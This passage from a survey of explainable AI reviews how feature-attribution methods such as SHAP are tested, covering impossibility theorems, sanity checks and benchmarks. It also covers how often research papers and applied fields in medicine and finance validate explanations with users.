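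### Different models with the same scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, which can be a population or a single comparison case. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

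Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives 0.4 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 0.6 to the comparison applicant, who earns £60,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −0.2, because no other feature can account for the difference. The attribution would be −0.2 whether the model's output was rising, falling or flat around £30,000. A second model could treat everyone earning about £30,000 the same as the first does but give the comparison applicant 0.1, and income's attribution would then be +0.3. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since each feature in an additive model has its own curve.

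The general theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include something outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a single training example is enough. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Then any rule for inferring local behaviour from the scores satisfies

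$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem means that no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Under the theorem, this inference is not guaranteed to be correct in general.

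A worst-case result might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and explained 20 examples per network. To measure how a network behaved, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then tested whether each method's scores predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

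The alternative they propose is to query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and someone wants to detect a change of $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, the chance of catching a sensitive model is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and the test never accuses an insensitive one. For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 queries, so the approach becomes expensive quickly. Counterfactual searches benefit from the same principle, because they can run the model on a proposed change before reporting it.

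### Scores for features that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a different objection, that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For the applicant with steady income and high debt, the only such set contains just debt, so income is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is +0.125. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a worse case, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the one irrelevant feature scores 0.1719 and the three relevant ones score −0.1198 each.

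To see how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and one faulty explanation is enough for the function to be counted, so the share of functions counted is much higher than the share of explanations that are faulty. The last column below divides their counts by the total number of explanations.

| Fault | Functions affected | Explanations affected |
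|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The first fault appears in nearly all explanations but is often mild. The second affects one explanation in ten and would mislead anyone who reads the scores as a ranking.

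A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. The model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. Otherwise, it outputs 1.5 if the second input is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first is enough to determine the output. Yet revealing it raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0, while the second input's is 0.25.

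Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the expected prediction, which SHAP divides among the features, rather than to Shapley's formula. They propose dividing a quantity taken from logic instead. In a simple version, a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The applicant with steady income and high debt then scores 0 on income and 1 on debt, which is a clear improvement. But the applicant who fails both tests scores 0.5 on each, whether the model requires both tests or adds 0.25 for each one passed. Although the new scores rule out irrelevant features, this applicant can't tell from them whether one change would be enough.

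### The replies, and some newer theorems

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, a 2023 follow-up to these arguments, anticipates two objections: that Shapley values have other definitions, and that the counterexamples are small and artificial. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) partly answers the second by constructing counterexamples for every even number of features from four upwards. These are still artificial, so they don't show how often SHAP scores fail in models that people use.

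A better defence is that SHAP is meant to divide the gap between one prediction and the average among the features. The +0.125 for income is correct for that purpose, and is misleading only if it is used to judge whether a different income would have changed the result. On this defence the mathematics remains correct, but SHAP loses many of the uses that make it popular, including advising applicants and looking for features that a model should ignore.

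Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, generalise the point by treating an explanation as a statistic that summarises a function, much as an average summarises data. They argue that an explanation is useful only if people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals and anchors meet this condition. Attribution methods are all presented as identifying the important features, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

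*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here presumably means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, a model may rely on income after one training run and on savings after the next. A faithful ranking has to change between the runs, while a stable one has to misrank the features for one of the runs or leave them tied. Counterfactuals can also change when a lender retrains its model.

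*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. With a single score for income and debt together, readers would at least not be led to think that passing one test helps. Other researchers drop the properties that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, only compares scores with each other, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing and their sum has no meaning. The method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that does not prove its scores are accurate.

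### Randomising the network

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check for heatmaps that replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, destroying what the network has learned, and computes the heatmap again. If the map explains the trained network, it should change. A second check retrains the network on shuffled labels. Some methods for images turned out to be independent of both the model and the data, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) recall in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. The best-known failure was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method whose maps still outlined the object in the picture after the network could no longer recognise it.

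If a method's scores don't change when the network does, that is strong evidence against the method. A change in the scores is only weak evidence that the method is correct. For example, reversing the sign of every score in a correct explanation would make it wrong, but the reversed scores would still change with the network.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau have since proved that a complete and linear attribution method must give nearly the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, provided that the model is close to linear, the method gives unused features a score of zero, and its scores vary smoothly with the model. They suggest that known weaknesses of that simple method, such as a tendency to behave like an edge detector, may therefore also affect more elaborate ones.

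Researchers have done less to extend the check to other kinds of explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automated measures, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found five sources that proposed versions of the parameter check and two that did so for the label check. They report documented use only for feature attribution, but think both checks could be adapted to concepts, examples, surrogates and written explanations.

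### Deleting the important features

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores and records how fast the prediction falls. A steep fall suggests that the scores identify the features the model relied on. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features back. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 sources that propose tests like these, which use an explanation to guide changes to the input.

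Deletion tests can underrate redundant features. For the applicant who fails both of the lender's requirements, a test that changed one feature at a time would find both unimportant, although together they explain the whole decision. Deleting pixels from a photograph also produces a strange image, and the network may be reacting to the grey patches rather than to the missing content. One remedy is to delete the pixels throughout the dataset and retrain the network so that it can get used to the patches. But the test then measures a different network, which may have learned to rely on something else.

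### A benchmark on tables, images and text

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, compares explanation methods on three types of data. For tables, they explained three models on each of two datasets, one about personal income and the other about credit. LIME's explanations imitated the models more closely, scoring between 0.96 and 0.999, while SHAP's scored between 0.61 and 0.91. They also tested whether removing high-scoring features affected the prediction, and SHAP beat LIME in five of the six cases. Which method is better therefore depends on the measure, though the second result is uncertain because its standard deviations ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

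The rule methods also varied in how closely they imitated the models. Anchors scored about 0.98 out of 1 on the income data but only 0.62 to 0.80 on the credit data. LORE, which builds rules from artificial cases near the input, scored about 0.98 on both.

For images, Bodria and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 100 random pictures from each of three collections. These are some of the results for ImageNet, the collection with the most detailed photographs:

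| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.139 |

Bodria and colleagues judge RISE the best method overall. On ImageNet, it ranked first of nine methods on the insertion test but fifth on deletion. XRAI, which scores whole regions, ranked second on insertion and eighth on deletion. RISE has an advantage because it makes its heatmaps by covering random parts of the picture and watching how the output changes, which is close to what the tests do. The researchers who introduced RISE also introduced these tests. Bodria and colleagues suspect that the tests favour methods that score single pixels over those that score regions.

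For text, none of the four attribution methods compared was clearly best. On each measure and each of the three collections of reviews, their average scores were within 0.05 of each other, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.33.

For the alternatives to attribution (concepts, prototypes and counterfactuals), the image comparison measured only running time, and most were slow. On pictures of handwritten digits, the counterfactual method CEM took thousands of times as long as Grad-CAM. Bodria and colleagues think that these alternatives produce more useful explanations than heatmaps and that people use heatmaps more because they are quicker and easier to obtain. The benchmark supports the claim about speed but did not test usefulness.

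### Data and models with known reasoning

The most direct test of an explanation would compare it with the right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 sources proposing ways to do this with specially prepared data, more than for any other kind of measure. For example, a researcher might generate loan records in which only debt affects repayment, train a model on them, and check whether the explanation points to debt.

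This test assumes that the model learned the planted rule. If the records also contain something that tracks debt, such as missed payments, the model may use that instead, and a faithful explanation would fail the test. The problem is greater when the "right answer" is a region that a person marked in a photograph. A network may recognise cows by the grass behind them, so an accurate heatmap would get a low score for highlighting grass. But a heatmap that always highlights the centre can score well, since photographers tend to put the subject there. Tests with human markings therefore tend to measure plausibility.

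Twelve sources propose using a model whose workings are already known, which avoids the first problem. Marques-Silva and Huang's check of all four-feature functions has the same advantage. But testing on a known model still requires an agreed definition of a correct score. For example, people who can all read the lender's rule can still disagree about whether income should score 0 or +0.125.

### When attribution methods disagree

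Researchers can also compare methods with each other, without knowing which explanation is correct. In one of Bodria and colleagues' examples, the correct label for a photograph of an ice-hockey game was "puck". LIME highlighted the ice, XRAI and Grad-CAM++ the player's stick, Grad-CAM the fans, and RISE the player. In another, two methods explained the same prediction about a person's income and gave opposite results on whether sex counted for or against a high income.

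*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) is a weak attempt to measure disagreement between explanation methods in medicine. It compared how 12 features were ranked by SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. The correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.46 to +0.24, and none was statistically significant. The paper's introduction contradicts this range by giving the highest correlation as 0.11. The most informative result is that SHAP ranked high blood pressure first and permutation importance ranked it last. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute this to correlated features, which the model can still use when the blood pressure values are shuffled.

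Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may calculate different quantities. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose building attributions from very simple functions, and one version of their approach scores each feature by its partial dependence. For the applicant with steady income and high debt, this gives 0.5 for income and 0 for debt, while SHAP gives +0.125 and −0.375. Methods can also agree and still be inaccurate, because those with the same mathematical properties can share the same faults.

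### Which explanations have tests

For their review, Dembinsky and colleagues considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and kept the 362 that proposed a measure or a new variant of one. They sorted more than 400 measures into 41 groups. Like the earlier scheme of Nauta and colleagues, theirs separates several qualities of an explanation, and faithfulness gets the most attention, with 18 groups aimed at it directly. Their figures for each type of explanation are:

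| Type of explanation | Groups of measures with documented use | Including those that could be adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogate models and rules | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 17 |

Attribution is far ahead of concepts and written explanations in the first column, but its lead is much smaller in the second. The second column records measures that the reviewers judged could work but that nobody has yet shown to work. The shortage of measures matters most for written explanations, which anyone can now get by asking a language model.

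The measures in the examples category are also unevenly spread. Many suit counterfactuals, such as whether the altered input gets the desired result (18 sources), how little it changes (25) and whether a person could act on it (7). An auditor who wants to check which training cases influenced a decision has far less choice, because the group of measures for that purpose has only two sources.

These counts reflect how many measures researchers have invented, but they are little guide to quality. Dembinsky and colleagues found few measures with a clear threshold for a good score. They also point out that tests that alter the model, such as randomisation, evaluate a method in general. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular heatmap is faithful needs to test that heatmap on the model it uses.

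### Why the scores don't share a scale

No single ranking can combine all these results, because the tests measure different things. A deletion score measures how fast a prediction falls when someone removes the parts of the input that a heatmap highlights. A counterfactual is a new input with no highlighted parts, so it is usually judged by whether it gets the desired result and how far it is from the original. Those measures don't apply to heatmaps, which don't include a new input. One could treat the features that a counterfactual changes as "important" and delete them, but the score would depend more on that conversion than on the counterfactual itself.

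Even a measure that seems to apply to every kind of explanation can mislead. Bodria and colleagues measured stability by dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the input, so a higher score means a less stable explanation. For one model of the credit data, SHAP scored 38 and LORE 726. But LORE's explanations are rules, and the size of a change in a rule depends on the method used to convert rules to numbers, so it isn't clear that LORE was 19 times less stable. Some researchers combine several measures into a weighted total, but a rejected applicant and a developer looking for a bug would choose different weights because they have different questions.

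A good score also doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone. A complete printout of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer. A counterfactual scores well if it reverses the decision with only a small change to the input. A high score mostly shows that the search worked, and an adversarial image can do extremely well on both measures.

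## How often research papers test their methods

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps anyone, and several groups of researchers have counted how often papers report such experiments. Their figures range from 0.7% to 22% of papers, mostly because the groups collected different papers and looked for experiments in different ways. None of these percentages measures how often researchers have tested counterfactuals.

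### New methods at twelve conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched the programmes of twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, and their percentages refer to the 312 that introduced a way of explaining a model. They read the main text of each paper but not the appendices, so they would have missed a user study reported only there. Searching by title, they would also have missed the paper that introduced integrated gradients and the one that brought influence functions to modern machine learning. Both appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, but neither title contains any of the search words.

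The reviewers sorted explanations into 14 types, and one paper could count under several. Feature importance, which includes SHAP and LIME scores, appeared in 27% of papers and heatmaps in 21%. Another 21% used localisation, which marks parts of the input as relevant without grading them. These are all forms of feature attribution, but adding their shares could count some papers more than once. Written explanations appeared in 12% of papers, prototypes in 11%, decision rules in 7% and decision trees in 4%. The prototype category also includes concepts, nearest neighbours and influential training cases, so one can infer little from the 11% about how common TCAV or training-data attribution was.

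Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, which is roughly 16 papers, or about 5% of all the papers.

These figures cover the tests that researchers report when they publish a new method. Other people may test it later, as Adebayo and colleagues did with older heatmap methods. Nauta and colleagues' percentages exclude 49 papers that applied or evaluated methods without introducing one. All but four of those papers came from 2019 and 2020, so follow-up work was becoming more common. The share of new methods with only anecdotal evidence was falling, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

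### The Co-12 properties

A quantitative evaluation can measure many different things. To separate them, Nauta and colleagues defined twelve properties of a good explanation, which they call the Co-12. Six concern the explanation's content, three its presentation, and three its user.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model |
| Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour |
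| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this outcome from other possible ones |
| Covariate complexity | Its features, and the way they combine, make sense to people |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| Confidence | It indicates how certain the prediction or the explanation is |
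| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know or believe |
| Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured one of these properties, 56 measured two, and only 19 measured four or more. The properties measured most often were coherence and one kind of completeness (whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs), followed by correctness.

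Coherence is another name for plausibility, so a paper could count towards the 58% just by showing that its heatmaps matched regions people had marked. The share of new methods tested for faithfulness must have been lower than 58%, perhaps much lower.

### Where the figure of 0.7% comes from

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined a much larger collection. They searched Scopus, a database of research literature, for papers in English whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term, and found 18,254 after excluding reviews and workshop papers. A narrower search for signs of testing with people reduced these to 253. Three people scored each of those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human evaluation in 128 of the rest, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

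Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the result depends heavily on the narrower search. It required "human", "user" or a close variant, followed almost immediately by a word for experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. The list left out "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 loan officers" unless it also contained a matching phrase. "Evaluation with users" would not match either, because the words are in the wrong order.

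The true share is therefore at least 0.7%, and other reviews suggest that it is well above that. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) analysed 97 papers with human evaluations from just five years, whereas Suh and colleagues found 128 from about a decade. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, although the two collections probably don't overlap completely.

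Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers that include a test with people to only 7%. That is a reasonable defence of their broader conclusion that most papers on explainable AI include no such test, but their data do not establish the "fewer than 1%" in their title.

All 237 on-topic papers that were read mentioned something like user testing or feedback in the title or abstract, but 109 contained no human evaluation of the explanations. Some of these claimed that the model was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels supplied by people. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a 2017 article by Miller and colleagues that criticised the lack of such testing, and five of those included no testing of their own.

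Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots, and several used only two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What the user studies lack

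Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in their larger collection. They report that most user studies are not reproducible, do not discuss their limitations, and include no baseline comparison or placebo explanations. Most also use participants and settings that are little like those the method is meant for.

A baseline shows what people can do without the explanation. Suppose loan officers who see SHAP scores catch 60% of a model's mistakes. This is a good result if officers who see only the model's prediction catch 40%, and a bad one if they catch 70%.

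A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the decision, such as "The model rejected this application after considering all the details provided." If applicants are as satisfied with that sentence as with a list of scores, their satisfaction is not evidence that the scores are informative. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing people who get an explanation with people who get none. It predicts that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will increase satisfaction in such a comparison. A study that measures only satisfaction and has no placebo could therefore make nearly every method look good.

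The number of participants also matters, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies and found that 170 did not justify their sample size. Of 117 quantitative papers, 94 stated their conclusions too broadly, for instance by writing that "people prefer" a type of explanation when the study had shown only that its participants did. Papers with broader conclusions tended to have larger samples, but the correlation was only about 0.2. A larger sample does not by itself justify a broader conclusion, since even a large study of students would provide little evidence about loan officers.

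### What recent machine-learning papers study

The conferences that Nauta and colleagues covered have changed since 2020. *Position*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), is a separate position paper from the one by Pičulin and colleagues at the same conference. It analyses 617 papers from the main general machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The researchers searched abstracts for keywords, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which papers were about explainability and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about them.

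| Claim in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Is mainly about concepts, including sparse autoencoders | 31% |
| Is mainly about the mechanisms inside a model | 19% |
| Is mainly about feature attribution | 18% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |
| Formally defines explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Is mainly about training-data attribution | 2% |

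Feature attribution is no longer the main topic at these conferences. The 18% isn't directly comparable with the earlier review's 27% for feature importance, because the earlier review counted every type of explanation in a paper and this one counted only the main subject. But concepts, which were a minor part of one category in the earlier scheme, are now the most common subject. Most of the newer work is therefore missing from the classification surveys that readers use to look for alternatives.

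The researchers checked the language model's work by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. This uncertainty matters most for the rarer findings. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in one paper out of ten, nearly all of the 11% would be false. The similar figures at all six conferences, from 8.6% to 11.4%, don't rule this out, because a constant error rate would produce the same pattern. The 11% is probably not that far off, since it is fairly easy to tell whether a paper describes a user study. The 56% is less certain, because it includes any paper that claims to test faithfulness, however poor the test.

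### Why the counts disagree

The counts differ in both the papers they include and the way they detect user studies:

| Count | Papers included | How the researchers detected user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 conferences | Reading the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 about explainability, from 3 conferences | Asking a language model about each paper | 11% |
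| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term | Searching titles and abstracts, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |

The collection of Pičulin and colleagues isn't in the table because every paper in it has a user study.

The method of detection probably explains much of the gap between 0.7% and the other two figures. The choice of papers also matters, because the 18,254 include any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract. A paper that used SHAP to study soil chemistry would count as not testing SHAP on people. Suh and colleagues accept that work aimed at scientific discovery may not need a user study, but they believe such papers are a small minority.

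Part of the drop from 22% to 11% may come from the two reviews covering different conferences, rather than from a decline in testing over time. Only a third of the papers in the earlier review came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Moshkovitz and colleagues also tried their procedure on two of the other conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), and found user studies in 19.2% and 19.6% of the papers. These percentages are close to the earlier 22%, but they seem to rest on very few papers, since they match 5 out of 26 and 11 out of 56. If all nine of the other conferences had a rate of about 19.5% and the three machine-learning ones had 11%, the earlier review's mix of conferences would give about 17%. On that rough estimate, the choice of conferences accounts for half of the drop.

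The change of subject may explain some of the rest. A researcher who traces circuits in a language model is often trying to learn how such models work, not to help someone like a loan officer or a patient. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they mainly criticize methods that are claimed to be useful to someone, but their 11% is a share of all the papers. The rate could be higher among papers that make such a claim.

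When a paper at a major AI conference introduces a new method, the chance that it includes a user study is between one in ten and one in five. The chance that domain experts took part is about one in twenty, if the 2014–2020 figure still holds.

### The missing category for counterfactuals

Nauta and colleagues did not give counterfactuals their own category. They reasoned that a counterfactual answers a different type of question but still takes the form of one of their 14 types. This fits their scheme, which sorts explanations by format. For the lender, "You would have been approved with low debt" would be text, and a real applicant who had low debt and got the loan would be a prototype. If the model read scanned payslips, a generated image of a payslip that would lead to approval would be "representation synthesis", their term for artificial examples.

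As a result, readers can't tell from the percentages how many of the 312 papers proposed counterfactuals, or how many of those had a user study. The labelled collection is online, and readers can filter it by type of explanation, but only by the same 14 types.

In their list of automated measures, eight papers measured how much a counterfactual changes the input, three measured how well it connects to real training data, and two measured how hard it would be for a person to act on. Some papers appear in more than one group, and none of the measures involves human participants. Researchers were clearly evaluating some counterfactuals by computer, but one can't say whether they evaluated most or only a few without knowing how many papers proposed counterfactuals.

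Suh and colleagues did not separate their results by type of explanation, and the 20 questions that Moshkovitz and colleagues put to the language model covered attribution, concepts, training data and internal mechanisms, but not counterfactuals or rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues nevertheless praise counterfactual research for having a precise goal, which makes its claims easier to test. That is a good reason to expect counterfactuals to be tested better than other alternatives, but the team's data can't show whether they have been.

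### What researchers and practitioners choose

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked with explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, 34 had used post-hoc methods, and the main results are for that group. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Type of method | Share of the 34 who used it |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Concept-based explanations | 29.4% |
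| Counterfactuals | 26.5% |
| Models interpretable by design | 26.5% |
| Explanations from language models | 23.5% |
| Internal mechanisms | 11.8% |
| Training-data attribution | 8.8% |

Attribution remained the usual choice among these respondents, although it was the main subject of fewer than a fifth of recent papers. Convenience may be one reason. Just over half (52.9%) chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. The survey doesn't break these answers down by type of method, so it can't show whether people who used attribution cared more about convenience than those who used counterfactuals. The answers do suggest that better testing alone would not make an alternative widely used if its software were hard to use.

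Even people who had settled on attribution did not agree on a method, naming 16 different techniques in 24 mentions. Almost a quarter of the 34 respondents had not known which explanation method to choose, and about as many had been unsure how to set its parameters.

Respondents' checks were often weak. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests whether the explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model. About a third used a quantitative measure, and four ran a user study. Eight did not evaluate correctness at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Still, 76.5% of respondents thought the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

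The nine people who had used only models interpretable by design were even happier. Seven said the model had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the other 34. Six of the nine cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. These differences may reflect easier problems or more committed users. The group is also so small that one answer changes its result by 11 percentage points.

The larger group, of 34 people, is also too small and too academic to represent practice in general. About 71% worked at universities and only six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply. Only three respondents said they had used explanations to comply with regulations, a purpose that is probably more common in banks and hospitals.

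## Which methods are used and tested in applied fields

Most people who explain a model use a method someone else invented. For example, they add SHAP or a heatmap to a model that grades tumours or scores loan applications. Reviews of this applied work show that some methods from the surveys are hardly used in certain fields. They also show that many researchers never check their explanations, and that many who do only judge whether the explanations look reasonable.

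### What researchers use

Saarela and Podgorelec's *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* is the broadest of these reviews, covering 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024. It excludes papers that introduced a general method without applying it. Health was the largest field, and the others ranged from earthquake prediction to credit card fraud. Of the papers, 79% used only post-hoc explanations, 12% used only models interpretable by design, and 9% used both. Feature importance was the most common form of explanation, while rules and counterfactuals were less common. Anchors were much less popular than SHAP or LIME.

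Some researchers who chose a transparent model still used feature scores. Papers reported feature importance for half of the tree-based models they presented as interpretable by design, and rules for only 38%. Of all the models presented as interpretable by design, 19% were deep neural networks, which surprised Saarela and Podgorelec. More than two thirds of those networks relied on some kind of visualisation, so a reader who filtered for interpretable models could easily end up with a picture that needs as much checking as any heatmap.

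For medicine, the most detailed count comes from Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*. They covered 371 studies of scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms, published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 305 used only post-hoc explanations, 21 used only models interpretable by design, and 45 combined the two. The reviewers sorted the 305 with the categories of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues:

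| Post-hoc explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Visualisation | 163 |
| Feature relevance | 111 |
| Several types together | 13 |
| Text | 7 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 6 |
| Simplification | 5 |

The first two rows make up 90% of the post-hoc studies and consist largely of feature attribution, since most of the visualisations were heatmaps. Few studies used counterfactuals. One looked for the smallest change to a scan that would alter the result, in order to make the model rely on the lesion rather than on misleading cues. Another made slight changes to imaging, clinical and molecular variables to find out what drove the response to treatment.

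Concepts and prototypes were a little more common than the table suggests, because some researchers built them into the model. Nine of the 21 interpretable-by-design studies constrained a deep network. Some of these networks report the shape or margin of a nodule when making a prediction, and one compares mammograms with learned prototypes. Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded tissue slides, but Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Their survey of more than 100 studies found that most methods were post-hoc, model-specific and local, which is also how heatmaps are usually described.

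Finance papers use a wider variety of methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance* (Černevičienė and Kabašinskas, 2024) reviewed 138 papers from 2005 to 2022, of which 44% were about credit management. Feature relevance accounted for 45% of the papers, simplification for 18%, and local explanation for 15%. Local explanation includes both LIME and counterfactuals, so its share is a poor measure of how often alternatives to attribution are used. A more detailed table in the review lists seven papers under counterfactuals, all of them on credit or risk scoring. Those seven are 5% of the 138, whereas in cancer imaging the whole category that includes counterfactuals came to less than 2%. The difference makes sense, because a rejected borrower may be able to act on a counterfactual about the size of a debt, but a patient cannot act on one about the size of a shadow on a scan.

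SHAP is close to standard in engineering and other fields that work with tables of numbers. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 papers from 2017 to 2023 that made predictions from numerical data. Ten were in civil engineering, eight in healthcare, six in energy, five in finance and four in environmental science. SHAP appeared in 35 of the 44. LIME was second, and partial dependence plots, the most popular alternative to feature scores, were third.

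### How search terms shape the counts

All these reviews started from papers that mention explanation in some form, so they can show which methods people choose when they explain a model, but not how often people explain models.

A review of AI in kidney disease fills part of that gap because its search contained no terms for explainability. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found 169 studies from 2021 to August 2026 that applied AI to the disease. Only 16 (9%) reported an explicit approach to explanation. Seven used SHAP, two of them with LIME, and one used another kind of feature importance. The other eight used various approaches, such as fuzzy models and nomograms (charts for calculating a risk by hand).

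The 9% figure depends on what counts as an explanation. Logistic regression appeared in 34 of the 169 studies and decision trees in 24, often alongside more complex models. Another reviewer might have counted some of these studies as interpretable by design. Saarela and Podgorelec point out that many papers use such models without calling them explainable AI. A search for "XAI" will miss most of those papers and so make post-hoc methods look more dominant than they are.

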